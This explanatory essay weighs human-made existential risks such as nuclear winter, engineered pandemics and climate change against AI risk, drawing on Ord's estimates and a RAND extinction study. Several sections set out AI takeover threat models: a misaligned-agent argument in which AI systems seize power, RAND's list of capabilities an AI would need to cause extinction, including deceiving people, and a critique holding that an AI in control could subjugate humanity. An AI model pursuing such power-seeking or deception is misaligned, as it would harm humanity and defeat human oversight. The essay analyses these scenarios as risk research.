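# Is humanity already its own main existential threat? The argument and its use in the debate over AI risk

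## What does it mean to say that humanity is already the main threat to itself?

Since the arrival of the atomic bomb in 1945, many scientists and philosophers have held that the greatest danger to humanity comes from its own weapons and technologies and from how its governments handle them. Writers have since extended the idea to engineered diseases, extreme climate change and a world tyranny that nobody could overthrow. People now also use it in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI), to answer those who fear that machines more capable than humans will take control of the future.

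### The terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord counts three forms of it: extinction, a collapse of civilisation with no recovery, and a dystopia with no way back. A global tyranny that its subjects could never undo is an example of the third, and it would be an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived. Such an irreversible state is usually called lock-in.

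Extinction risk is the narrower risk that no humans survive. The standard example is the impact of an asteroid ten kilometres across, like the one that struck 66 million years ago, although ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, notes that some scholars expect a few human populations to survive even that. Humanity will die out eventually, whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down, so Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, reserves "catastrophe" for extinction that comes early.

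Anthropogenic risk is risk that arises from human activity, such as nuclear war, as opposed to natural risk, such as a supervolcano. The distinction is not always clear. ÓhÉigeartaigh, for example, groups natural pandemics with the human-linked threats because contact between people does so much to spread them.

AI is also an anthropogenic risk, which causes much confusion. People would have built the dangerous system, so an AI catastrophe would in one sense be another way for humanity to destroy itself, and "humanity is its own main threat" would be true almost by definition. The comparison with AI is meaningful only if it separates the harm people do through their own decisions, with tools they control, from the harm an AI system does by pursuing its own goals against people's wishes.

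### Three claims in one

Even with the terms fixed, the thesis bundles together three claims, and a person can accept one and reject the next.

One meaning is that human societies are capable of ending or permanently crippling their own future. Evidence from physics, biology and agriculture would have to show that existing weapons could, through smoke, failed harvests or infection, kill everyone or cause a loss that no later generation could repair. Showing that a war could kill billions would not be enough.

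Another claim, about disposition, is that societies are liable to use those means by choice, accident or neglect. The evidence is the historical record of how often leaders have come close to doing so and whether something dependable stopped them. Ord's leading case is the Soviet submarine B-59 on 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis. American ships were dropping depth charges around it as warning shots, and the crew had no radio contact and did not know whether war had begun. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered them to ready a nuclear torpedo, and the political officer gave the agreement that the rules required. On the group's three other submarines, the agreement of those two officers would have been enough. B-59 happened to be carrying the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, whose consent was therefore also needed, and he refused.

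Nobody on board B-59 wanted to end humanity, and by Ord's account neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev wanted a war. That same day, a Soviet general shot down an American reconnaissance plane against Khrushchev's orders. So the "disposition" lies more in the arrangements under which frightened and badly informed people act than in any death wish. How much B-59 proves about it is debatable, since somebody did prevent the launch. Ord attributes the escape to luck, which seems right in this case, since the extra consent was needed only because one officer happened to be travelling on that submarine.

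The remaining claim is that this danger is greater than any other, including AI. Supporting it would require probabilities for each danger, over the same period and for the same kind of outcome. These are easier to estimate for natural dangers, which have a long record, than for advanced AI, which has none. Ord accepts that humanity is a greater danger to itself than nature is, but also writes that biotechnology and advanced AI may pose much greater risk this century than nuclear war or climate change, and assigns the highest probability to AI. A reader can therefore accept nearly everything in *The Precipice* and still reject the full thesis.

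### The idea since 1945

The early texts are about capability, and their claims are more cautious than their reputation suggests. Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine other scientists and thinkers signed *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955) after an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini had spread radioactive dust over a Japanese fishing crew. Nine of the eleven held Nobel prizes, according to McMaster University's *I am gladly willing to sign your excellent statement*. They wrote that the loss of London, New York and Moscow would be one of the minor disasters of a war with such weapons, and that the world might recover from it in a few centuries. They feared the fallout, which would reach a far wider area than the blast. They thought a war with many hydrogen bombs might "quite possibly" end the human race, but said that no expert they knew of called the worst outcome certain. They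 also doubted that a ban would be enough, because both sides would start building the bombs again once a war began.

The German-born philosopher Günther Anders took that last thought much further. In *Reflections on the H Bomb*, published in the American magazine *Dissent* in 1956, he wrote that the mark of omnipotence was no longer the power to create from nothing but the power to reduce everything to nothing, and that humans now held that power. A year later, in *Commandments in the Atomic Age*, he argued that destroying every bomb would bring only a respite, because people would still know how to make them, and so humanity had to make sure it never used them.

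Anders also argued that people might fail at that task because they can build things whose effects they cannot imagine. In his account, a person can repent of one murder and perhaps picture ten, but no one can feel the deaths of a hundred thousand, so feeling does not stop people from causing them. This is an early claim about human disposition. Anders reworked the material into a discussion paper for students in Berlin, *Theses for the Atomic Age* (1960). Bousquet's *Nuclear existentialism* (2024) places Anders in the same philosophical current as Karl Jaspers and Hans Morgenthau.

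By 1982, the suspected mechanism had changed. In *The Fate of the Earth* (Schell, 1982), the American journalist Jonathan Schell gave most weight to damage to the ozone layer. Nuclear explosions put nitric oxide into the upper atmosphere, where it destroys ozone and so lets more ultraviolet light reach the Earth's surface. This light scalds crops, blinds animals and insects, and kills the small organisms at the base of the ocean's food chain. Schell relied on a 1975 report by the US National Academy of Sciences, which estimated that 10,000 megatons of explosions would remove 30 to 70 per cent of the ozone over the Northern Hemisphere and 20 to 40 per cent over the Southern. The world's nuclear arsenals then held about 20,000 megatons.

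Schell concluded that a full-scale war *could* cause extinction, and his book lists the ways extinction might be avoided: the war may never come, the two sides may hold weapons back, the effects may be moderate, or the living world may withstand them. Martin replied in *The fate of extinction arguments* that even the case for a significant possibility of extinction did not stand up to examination.

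Schell's next use of this uncertainty is more questionable. He argued that the probability of extinction may be a fraction, but the stake is infinite, and a fraction of infinity is still infinity, so people must act as though extinction were certain to follow. Even if this strengthens the case against nuclear weapons, it doesn't support the claim that humanity is the main threat to itself. An asteroid also has some chance of ending humanity, and an AI system may too, and if every such chance weighs the same, none of them can be the main threat.

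Ord's book widened the subject from one weapon to human power in general. Ord argues that the threat humanity poses to itself overtook the threats from nature with the first atomic explosion, and that human wisdom has not kept up with human power (elsewhere Ord likens humanity to an adolescent). In this view, later technologies raise the danger further. The part of the argument about natural threats can be checked.

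### What a long survival rules out

In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019), Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall tried to work out how large the risk from nature could be. They started from the fact that humans are still here, because adding up the risks from asteroids, eruptions and other known hazards would miss undiscovered ones.

Suppose the chance of natural extinction is the same every year, at a rate $\mu$. The probability of lasting at least $t$ years is then $e^{-\mu t}$. If $\mu$ were 1 in 20,000, a species would have about one chance in 22,000 of lasting 200,000 years, which is a conservative age for *Homo sapiens*. A rate that high is hard to believe. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues turned this round and asked which rates would make the survival record too surprising:

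- At any rate above 1 in 14,000 a year, humans would have had less than about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting 200,000 years.
- At any rate above 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been less than one in ten.
- The genus *Homo*, which includes extinct relatives such as *Homo erectus*, goes back about two million years. With that longer record, the one-in-ten standard gives 1 in 870,000.

People usually quote the last figure, which comes to roughly 1 in 8,700 per century. It is also the least secure of the three. A rate at the limit would still have given the genus a one in ten chance of surviving, and several human species died out along the way. Still, the figure fits the fossil record reasonably well. After a correction for gaps in the record, the median human-like species lasted about 970,000 years.

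Only survivors can do this calculation, so the risk may have been high all along and our ancestors lucky. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this objection with a model in which a species must reach some further stage, such as language or science, before it can study its own past. If that stage arrives by chance in a single step, the bounds loosen by less than a factor of two, however rare the step is. This is because, where extinction is very likely, the few species that reach science mostly do so quickly, and they would look back on a shorter history than ours. The bounds fail only if science nearly always needs something like 200,000 years and almost never comes early, which the researchers think implausible. Some human groups in Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe.

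None of this applies to nuclear weapons, because the method works only for risks that have stayed constant or fallen. Nuclear weapons didn't exist before 1945, so surviving those 200,000 years is no evidence that they are safe. The 81 years since then are too few to narrow the risk much. Under the same formula and one-in-ten standard, they rule out only an extinction risk above about 1 in 35 per year. Nuclear weapons could therefore pose no extinction risk, or they could make extinction likely within a lifetime.

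The claim that human-made risk is larger therefore needs other evidence, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues admit that theirs is far more speculative. They take Kennedy's remark that the odds of nuclear war in 1962 were between one in three and even, and suppose that one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction. On those figures, the extinction risk that year would have been more than four times their most cautious natural bound and more than 250 times their tightest one. The result depends mostly on the one-in-a-thousand figure, which is an assumption. Still, the natural bound is so low that even a fairly small human-made risk would exceed it.

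ÓhÉigeartaigh reports a caution from the risk researcher Seth Baum that modern societies have weaknesses early humans did not, so a hazard early humans survived might do more damage today. If so, most of the added risk would be human-made, which somewhat supports the thesis. The bound also applies only to extinction. Early humans had no global civilisation to lose, so their survival doesn't show how easily nature could cause ours to collapse permanently.

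### The misaligned-agent argument

The other half of the comparison needs a different kind of support, since no record exists of living alongside machines more capable than people. What there is instead is an argument. A misaligned agent is one whose goals conflict with the interests of the people it affects. Grace and Young (2024), in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, give a short version of the case that AI systems will be such agents, and AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents* is a longer one from the same research group. Put together, the steps are these:

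1. People will build AI systems at least as capable as any human at nearly every task, and much better at some. (The argument does not need superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.)
2. Some of these systems will be agents: they will pursue goals on their own, because that is useful to whoever deploys them, or because training produces such behaviour unasked.
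3. Their goals will be incompatible with human welfare. Nobody can write down what humans want, training may instil something other than what the developers intended, and almost any goal gives an agent a reason to gather resources and power.
4. Being more competent, the systems will get that power, either in a rapid takeover or by slowly accumulating wealth and influence.
5. They will therefore control the future and use it in ways that are about as bad for people as extinction.

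This is a forecast of what happens if nobody makes a special effort to prevent it. AI Impacts rates it as suggestive but not watertight, and Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, finds gaps at each step. Two of these gaps matter a good deal here. Like most human employees, a system can usefully work towards a goal without seizing every means of achieving it. And people's values already differ, so a system whose values were slightly off might rule the future no worse than some other human would. That depends on how far off its values are, and nobody has measured how far is too far.

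Both gaps come from looking at people. Writers who compare humanity with the agent in the argument draw two conclusions. Some conclude that there is less to fear from AI. Like that agent, companies and other organised groups are more capable than any individual and have goals that conflict with other people's welfare, yet they have not destroyed the world. Grace and Young list the objection that anyone who accepts the argument must explain why corporations are not an existential risk too. Some go further and say that if human groups are the more dangerous agents, worry about AI is misplaced.

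Others find that humanity's record makes them more afraid of AI. Humans came to dominate other animals by thinking and coordinating better, and the future of orangutans now depends on what people decide. Grace and Young ask whether orangutans, given the choice, should have felt safe inventing humans.

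## Could human societies wipe out humanity with what they have now?

People who answer fears of AI by pointing at humanity usually assume that humanity can already destroy itself, but whether it can depends on what they mean by "destroy". A war or an epidemic could kill hundreds of millions of people and leave most governments standing. A larger disaster could make civilisation collapse, bringing down governments, trade and industry across the world. Even that would not be extinction if enough people survived to continue the species. Most of the evidence is about mass death and collapse, though people often cite it as if it were about extinction.

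### Nuclear arsenals and nuclear winter

In 2023 nine countries held about 12,500 nuclear warheads, according to figures that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites. Russia had 5,889 and the United States 5,244. The total has fallen from a peak of more than 70,000 in the 1980s, partly because of treaties, but those treaties have been lapsing. New START, the last one to limit the long-range warheads that the United States and Russia could deploy, expired in February 2026 after the single five-year extension its terms allowed. Ross (2025) reports in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that nearly every nuclear-armed state is modernising or enlarging its arsenal. The United States expects to keep its next land-based missile in service until about 2075. In 2017 a large group of non-nuclear states adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

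Even if every one of these warheads exploded, the blasts would miss most of humanity. What might kill people in countries that nobody attacked is a change in the climate, which scientists call nuclear winter. The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that Congress had asked for, traces it from the explosion to the harvest:

1. The heat of the explosion sets fire to whatever will burn, sometimes kilometres away. The blast wave wrecks buildings and starts more fires.
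2. Where there is enough fuel, the separate fires can merge into a firestorm, in which hot air rises in one strong column. The burning gives off soot.
3. The rising air carries the soot upwards. In the lower atmosphere, rain and settling remove it fairly quickly. In the stratosphere, above the weather, soot absorbs sunlight, warms the air around it, rises further and can stay for years.
4. The soot spreads round the world and blocks sunlight. The land cools and rainfall drops. The heated stratosphere also loses ozone, so more ultraviolet light gets through.
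5. Growing seasons shorten and harvests fail, including in countries far from the war.

The most quoted estimate of the effects of nuclear war comes from Xia and colleagues (2022). ÓhÉigeartaigh cites it alongside work by more sceptical modellers. In its worst case, 4,400 warheads of 100 kilotons each strike the United States, Russia, China and four American allies, and the fires put 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. Average temperatures over cropland then fall by as much as 14.8 °C (in the last ice age, the whole world averaged about 5 °C colder than now). Three to four years after the war, the main crops yield about 90 per cent fewer calories. The explosions kill 360 million people, and by the end of the second year there is no food for 5.3 billion of the 6.7 billion people in the study, which used population figures for 2010.

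The 5.3 billion is the number of people the remaining food could not keep alive. It assumes that countries stop trading food, people eat half the grain that would have gone to livestock, and stocks from before the war are gone after a year. The model leaves out some responses that would lower the figure. Farmers don't switch to hardier crops or build greenhouses, and nobody produces food that needs little light. ALLFED, an organisation that works on feeding people after global disasters, studies such foods, but *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* lists field trials under nuclear-winter conditions as still to be done. The model also leaves out problems that would raise the figure, such as radioactive contamination, extra ultraviolet light and the loss of fuel and fertiliser.

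Even in this worst case there is food for about 1.4 billion people, more than were alive in 1850. Australia fares best because its wheat crop is little affected. If the model is right, a war between the United States and Russia would kill most of humanity and very probably bring down civilisation across the northern hemisphere, but it would fall far short of causing extinction.

### Why scientists disagree about the soot

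Xia and colleagues fed each amount of soot into the climate model as a starting point instead of calculating how much a war would make, and all their later results depend on that amount. The dispute about such amounts has mostly concerned a smaller war, in which India and Pakistan each explode 50 bombs about the size of the Hiroshima bomb. Mills and colleagues (2014), at American universities and a civilian research centre, found that this war would cool the globe for decades. Reisner, D'Angelo, Koo and colleagues (2018), in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, found only a slight effect. They work mainly at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. Hess (2020), in *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan*, compared the teams' assumptions.

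| | Mills and colleagues | Reisner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel on the ground | 126 to 945 kg per square metre, estimated for the 50 main urban targets | About 9 kg per square metre, from a suburb of Atlanta |
| Type of fire | A firestorm, as at Hiroshima | A mass fire that does not become a firestorm |
| Soot | 5 million tonnes | 3.7 million tonnes |
| Where the soot starts | 9 to 13.5 km up | Mostly below 9 km |
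| Result | The coldest surface temperatures in 1,000 years | Small changes for up to five years |

The two amounts of soot are similar, so the difference in outcome comes mainly from how high the soot rose. In the Mills simulations, 60 to 70 per cent of it reached the stratosphere within a couple of weeks. In the Los Alamos simulations, most of it stayed low enough for rain to wash it out. Both teams used the same climate model, and when Reisner's team started the model with the soot distributed as in Mills's simulations, they also got strong cooling that lasted a decade or more. The disagreement is therefore almost entirely about how cities burn, rather than how high-altitude soot would affect the climate.

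Evidence from the Second World War suggests that a firestorm needs at least 40 kilograms of fuel per square metre. Robock and colleagues, some of whom have been in the nuclear winter camp since the 1980s, objected that the Atlanta suburb had far less. They also objected that the simulated air was too dry and stable for clouds to form over the fire, which matters because cloud formation releases heat that lifts smoke. Finally, they objected that the simulation covered 40 minutes, whereas Hiroshima, Hamburg and Tokyo burned for hours.

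Reisner and colleagues (2019), in *Reply to Comment by Robock et al*, answered with new simulations. With 40 kilograms of fuel per square metre the soot roughly doubled, but with 720 it rose only about sixfold, because a very intense fire runs short of oxygen. They conceded that they had not produced a firestorm and that the effect of clouds needed more research. But they argued that a firestorm was unlikely in Indian and Pakistani cities, since concrete buildings would collapse into rubble and smother the flames. They also argued that a short simulation was good enough, because most of the soot able to reach the upper atmosphere is released early in a fire.

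The reply is less reassuring than it sounds. Six times 3.7 million tonnes is about 22 million tonnes, over four times what Mills assumed. If South Asian cities hold that much fuel, the mild result also depends on little of the soot rising high, and on the simulations having overstated the soot by a factor of 10 to 100 because they turned all the burnt fuel into soot. Both may be true. Wildfire smoke can reach the stratosphere and rise further there, as it did after the 2017 fires in British Columbia, but those fires put up thousands of times less soot than the 150 million tonnes in the American-Russian case. A third group's paper, *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, combined a model of single fire plumes with a global model and found an intermediate result, with effects lasting about four years.

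None of these India-Pakistan simulations directly tests the figure of 5 billion deaths, because a war between the United States and Russia would involve larger bombs, many more of them and different cities. Reisner has simulated a 100-kiloton explosion over Los Angeles and another over Chicago, and Hess reports that neither produced a firestorm. These results count somewhat against the 5 billion figure, but they are weak evidence that a firestorm could not occur, because the model has never produced one.

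Ross notes that the scientists' views divide largely by employer. Those at universities and civilian agencies tend to predict severe cooling, while those at the weapons laboratories tend to stress the uncertainty. Ross suspects the laboratories of protecting a nuclear strategy that their budgets depend on. That may explain which questions each side likes to ask, but it doesn't settle how much soot a burning concrete city gives off.

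The National Academies review didn't settle the question either. It did no modelling of its own and declined to tie any war to a particular outcome. It found the greatest uncertainty in the first and last steps, how the fires would burn and how people would respond. It also judged that many earlier studies had assumed wars larger than today's arsenals would allow, and that a country would be more likely to use half its weapons than all of them. Its largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, fewer than half of Xia's 4,400. The review was not asked to study fallout, the danger that most worried Russell and Einstein.

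Researchers still use the disputed soot estimates. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) uses simulations with 5 and 150 million tonnes of soot to estimate the extra deaths from skin cancer in the United States, China and Russia. A United Nations panel is due in 2027 to publish its own assessment of the effects of nuclear war.

Nuclear war could cause mass death whether or not its soot led to famine. Xia's estimate of 360 million deaths covers the explosions alone. It is uncertain whether nuclear war could also starve billions, and even the scientists who think it could do not predict extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, and sees a greater danger in its weakening people's ability to cope with the next disaster.

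### Engineered disease

Unlike a bomb, a disease can spread to people nobody targeted. Diseases that European colonists brought to the Americas killed about 90 per cent of the indigenous population, by one estimate ÓhÉigeartaigh cites. The 1918 influenza killed 1 to 5 per cent of the world's population. But ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible work showing how a natural pandemic alone could end the species. It would have to reach nearly everybody, and kill or sterilise nearly everybody it reached.

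The worry is that people could make a disease worse than any found in nature. Several leading states once ran large biological weapons programmes, and the Soviet Union secretly continued its own for years after signing the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans them. These weapons were meant for winning wars, and a disease that would also kill the attacker's own population is of little use for that.

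A few groups have wanted such a disease. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo hoped to wipe out everyone except its several thousand members. Its attempt to use anthrax failed, and its nerve agent attacks were local. Advances in biology are reducing the money and skill needed for such work, with or without help from AI, so a similar group might do far more harm in future.

Experts disagree about how much harm an engineered pandemic could do. Gopal and colleagues (2023) describe how one could end civilisation, either by spreading so fast that food, water, power and policing break down or by infecting most of humanity before anyone notices. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie judged the chance of outright extinction from an engineered agent to be extremely low, while Ord puts the risk from engineered pandemics at about 1 in 30 over the next century. These estimates differ partly because Ord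 counts every kind of existential catastrophe, not only extinction.

In 2024 Adamala and colleagues, a group of leading biologists, warned of a different danger. The molecules of all known life have a particular handedness, as gloves do, and researchers had begun to discuss building "mirror" bacteria from molecules of the opposite handedness. The group, which includes the scientists best placed to build such bacteria, called for a halt to that work. They thought mirror bacteria would probably escape the predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check and get past the immune systems of humans, animals and plants. An organism that attacked crops and wildlife as well as people would leave survivors far fewer places to hide than a human disease would. Mirror bacteria may be the most plausible biological route to extinction that anyone has described, but nobody has made one, so they are evidence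 about what humanity may soon be able to do.

### Extreme climate change

Climate change happens slowly enough for people to move and adapt, and nobody is causing it as a weapon. Both Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill conclude that it is very unlikely to cause extinction directly. In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Kemp and colleagues challenged this confidence, arguing that researchers had left the worst cases "dangerously unexplored".

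*Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction* (Kemp, 2023) gives some evidence that high levels of warming are neglected. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the United Nations body that reviews climate research. In a survey of IPCC authors, over 60 per cent expected warming of at least 3 °C by the end of the century, yet fewer than a tenth of the mentions of temperature rise in IPCC reports concern 3 °C or more. One neglected possibility comes from a simple model in which very high carbon dioxide levels break up the low clouds that shade much of the ocean, adding about 8 °C to the warming that has already taken place.

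Kemp mainly argues that heat would do its damage in combination with other problems. The Maya city of Caracol went through two similar droughts. It showed few signs of trouble during one but broke down during the other, when war and inequality had already weakened it. Something similar could happen today if countries sprayed particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight and hold temperatures down, and a nuclear war or pandemic then stopped the spraying. Warming that would otherwise have taken decades would arrive within years, when the war or pandemic had already devastated the world.

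This is a good reason to study several disasters together, but it does not make the case that they could cause extinction. Kemp admits that nobody has made a comprehensive scientific assessment of the question, and that the academic papers which call warming an existential threat do not explain how high temperatures would lead to mass death. Kemp also criticises Ord for defining existential risk by humanity's "potential", because people with different values will disagree about what that is. The criticism has some force against claims about permanent loss, but extinction means the same thing whatever one's values are, and the papers still do not explain how warming would cause it.

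### RAND's attempt to find a way

Most researchers in this area start from a danger and estimate how many people it would kill. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025), Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, started from extinction and looked for a way to bring it about. Vermeer explained in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove this. They ignored whether an AI would want to kill everyone and asked only whether it could succeed, using nuclear weapons, pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate. People also have these tools or could build them, so most of the answers apply equally to human attackers.

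The RAND team concluded that nuclear weapons could not wipe out humanity. There are too few to hit everyone or irradiate all the world's farmland, and even if an attacker targeted the places with the most fuel to burn, the fires would send up less ash than the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs. The team considered pathogens a greater threat. It thought it plausible that an engineered disease could kill almost everyone it reached, but isolated communities would shut themselves off, and someone or something would have to go after them to complete the extinction. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the report's conclusion that the team could not tell whether pathogens were a likely extinction risk, but could not rule it out.

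The climate scenario was the one that contradicted the researchers' hypothesis. Industry can already make gases that warm the planet far more strongly than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic made each year, would leave nowhere on Earth cool enough to live. The researchers called this a true extinction threat, and according to The Sociable they weren't sure what AI would add to it.

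This is the best evidence here that humanity has the means to end itself, although nobody has stockpiled the gas, even though the chemistry is known. Someone would have to make several hundred million tonnes of it and hide the work from every government that would want to stop it. The crew of B-59 might have started a war by mistake, but production on this scale would have to be deliberate. The team also concluded that extinction is implausible in all three scenarios unless someone deliberately seeks it, and that even then the attacker would face great obstacles.

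Vermeer writes in Scientific American that humans "don't need AI's help to destroy ourselves". The study supports this only if "destroy" means something less than extinction, or if the humans are a large, secretive and suicidal organisation. The team listed four things an AI would need: the aim of causing extinction, control over the necessary physical systems, the ability to deceive or persuade people for long enough, and the ability to keep operating without them. A human group would also struggle with the last, because its members would be dying with everyone else before they had killed the final survivors.

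In June 2025 the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns about such risks, published a critique titled *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. The group objected that a machine much more intelligent than the RAND team need not limit itself to the three methods the team had thought of. It also argued that conquerors rarely need to kill many people. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly one in every 8,000 of the country's inhabitants. Once an AI was in control, the group argued, it could take as long as it liked to kill everyone.

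One reader replied that the critique needed a concrete example, and that RAND had deliberately considered only techniques that could kill everyone. Both points seem fair, but the critics are right that RAND tested a narrow question. Its results cannot show that humanity is safe from permanent subjugation, by machines or by other people, because a ruler can force people to obey without being able to kill everyone.

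### Whether the survivors could recover

The RAND study illustrates how hard the last step is with a simple calculation. If a disaster kills a fraction $f$ of a population $N$, the number of survivors is $N(1-f)$. For 8 billion people and a death rate of 99.99 per cent,

$$8{,}000{,}000{,}000 \times 0.0001 = 800{,}000.$$

Vermeer reckons that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. Reducing humanity to 8,000 survivors would take a death rate, $f$, of 99.9999 per cent. For a disease, $f$ is the share of people infected multiplied by the share of infected people who die. A disease that killed everyone it infected but missed one person in a hundred would leave 80 million people alive.

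The distribution of survivors matters as much as their number. If the 800,000 were scattered evenly, a town that once had 50,000 people would have five left, probably strangers to one another, with little idea whether anyone else was alive. But survivors on a few remote islands would have families, boats, local food and people who knew how to run things. A disease that isolated communities escape would tend to leave survivors in groups like these, so the outlook would be better than one would guess from the number alone.

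Food would be less of a problem than it sounds, at least at first. A one-month supply for 8 billion people contains enough calories to feed 800,000 people for over 800 years. Most of it would spoil or be out of reach, but survivors who found even a little would have some years to learn to farm. A nuclear winter would make that much harder, because it would ruin harvests for about a decade while more than a billion people competed for the same stored food.

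Further shocks could still kill the survivors of a first catastrophe. RAND researchers, quoted in The Sociable, point out that a pathogen would not need to be so lethal if someone also fired nuclear weapons at the places where people survived, and that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe. The long survival record that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used offers limited reassurance, because early humans knew how to live without industry and few people now do.

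Humanity might also survive a nuclear war without recovering from it. A commenter on the essay *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction* pointed out that if survivors never regained industrial technology, the war might still count as an existential catastrophe. They would also have lost the means to deflect an asteroid. The commenter thought a permanent loss of industry was fairly unlikely too. Survivors would inherit libraries, tools and large amounts of refined metal, though much of the most accessible coal and oil has already been used.

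Kemp lists dozens of empires and kingdoms that broke up, from the Bronze Age states of the eastern Mediterranean to western Rome, and other complex societies later grew up in many of the same places. In most of those cases, though, neighbouring peoples had kept their crops, trades and writing. After a worldwide collapse there might be no such neighbours, so we can't tell from past collapses whether it would be permanent. Existing weapons could certainly cause a global catastrophe and may be able to cause a collapse of civilisation, but nobody has shown that they could cause extinction.

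## Is human self-destruction more likely than a catastrophe from AI?

Calling humanity a greater danger than AI requires knowing not only what existing weapons could do, but also how likely each disaster is and how likely it would be to be permanent. Nobody can measure either probability for events that have never happened, so the debate relies on educated guesses, surveys and calculations from near misses.

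### Ord's estimates

The most quoted estimates come from Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. For each danger, Ord gives the chance that it will cause an existential catastrophe within about a hundred years. In 2020, the researcher Michael Aird put all of these estimates into a public database, along with dozens by other people.

| Cause | Ord's estimate for the next hundred years |
|---|---|
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
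| Asteroid or comet | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcano | 1 in 10,000 |
| **All natural risks** | **1 in 10,000** |
| "Naturally" arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other anthropogenic risks | 1 in 50 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen anthropogenic risks | 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
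| **All anthropogenic risks** | **1 in 6** |
| **Total** | **1 in 6** |

"Other" anthropogenic risks cover lasting dystopias, nanotechnology, radical scientific experiments, microbes brought back from other planets, and aliens. "Unforeseen" risks are dangers nobody has thought of yet. Ord warns that any of these figures could easily be three times too high or too low.

Ord has explained how two of the figures break down. For nuclear war, Ord multiplies a 5 per cent chance of a full-scale war this century by a 2 per cent chance that such a war would permanently end humanity's prospects. For AI, it is a 50 per cent chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity, times a 20 per cent chance that they then lose control of the future:

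$$0.05 \times 0.02 = 0.001 \qquad\qquad 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1$$

Ord thinks superhuman AI is ten times as likely as a full-scale nuclear war, and ten times as likely to cause an irreversible catastrophe if it comes (20 per cent against 2 per cent). The second judgement is more debatable. Ord defends the 20 per cent by saying that the people trying to align AI with human values find it extremely difficult and are not very hopeful. Even 2 per cent is high for the chance that a nuclear war would cause human extinction. Luke Oman, who helped to model nuclear winter, put the chance that nobody would survive the worst soot scenario at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. Nearly all of Ord's nuclear risk must therefore come from a collapse with no recovery.

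In *The Precipice Revisited* (February 2024), Ord reviewed the main risks but gave no new numbers, because the old ones were rounded so heavily and "none of them have moved that far". Ord judged that climate risk had fallen, because emissions were no longer heading for the worst path and the IPCC had narrowed its likely range for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide from 1.5–4.5 °C to 2.5–4 °C. Nuclear risk had risen because of the war in Ukraine, a probable arms race and the withdrawal of a donor that had supplied about 45 per cent of the money for work on nuclear peace. Ord found the changes in pandemic and AI risk too mixed to say whether either had risen or fallen. Language models had learned a great deal about human values and were not inherently agents, but the world's largest companies were racing each other to build them. In an interview for *Will AI Destroy Humanity?*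 (2025), Ord called the case for AI risk "certainly less speculative now" and regretted that developers had since trained language models to behave more like agents.

### Whether AI counts as a human danger

Ord includes AI among the anthropogenic risks that make up more than 99.9 per cent of his estimate of total existential risk. Their share would be at least as high if AI were the only danger, so it can't be a reason to worry less about AI.

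The figures are more informative with AI in its own column. If the remaining human-made dangers are independent of one another, the chance that at least one of them causes an existential catastrophe is

$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{30}\right)^2\left(1-\tfrac{1}{50}\right)\left(1-\tfrac{1}{1000}\right)^3\left(1-\tfrac{1}{10{,}000}\right)\approx 8.7\%.$$

Subtracting AI's 10 per cent from Ord's total of 1 in 6 gives 6.7 per cent (the two answers differ because Ord rounded all his figures). The risk from AI is therefore slightly higher than the risk from all the other human dangers combined, but the difference is much smaller than the threefold error Ord allows on each figure, so it would be fairer to call the two risks about equal.

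However, the human side of this tie comes mostly from dangers that don't exist yet. Unforeseen and "other" risks make up more than half of it, and engineered pandemics most of the rest. Existing dangers (nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage and natural pandemics) add up to about 0.3 per cent, around a thirtieth of the figure for AI. If "humanity is already its own main threat" refers to the means people have today, Ord's numbers contradict it.

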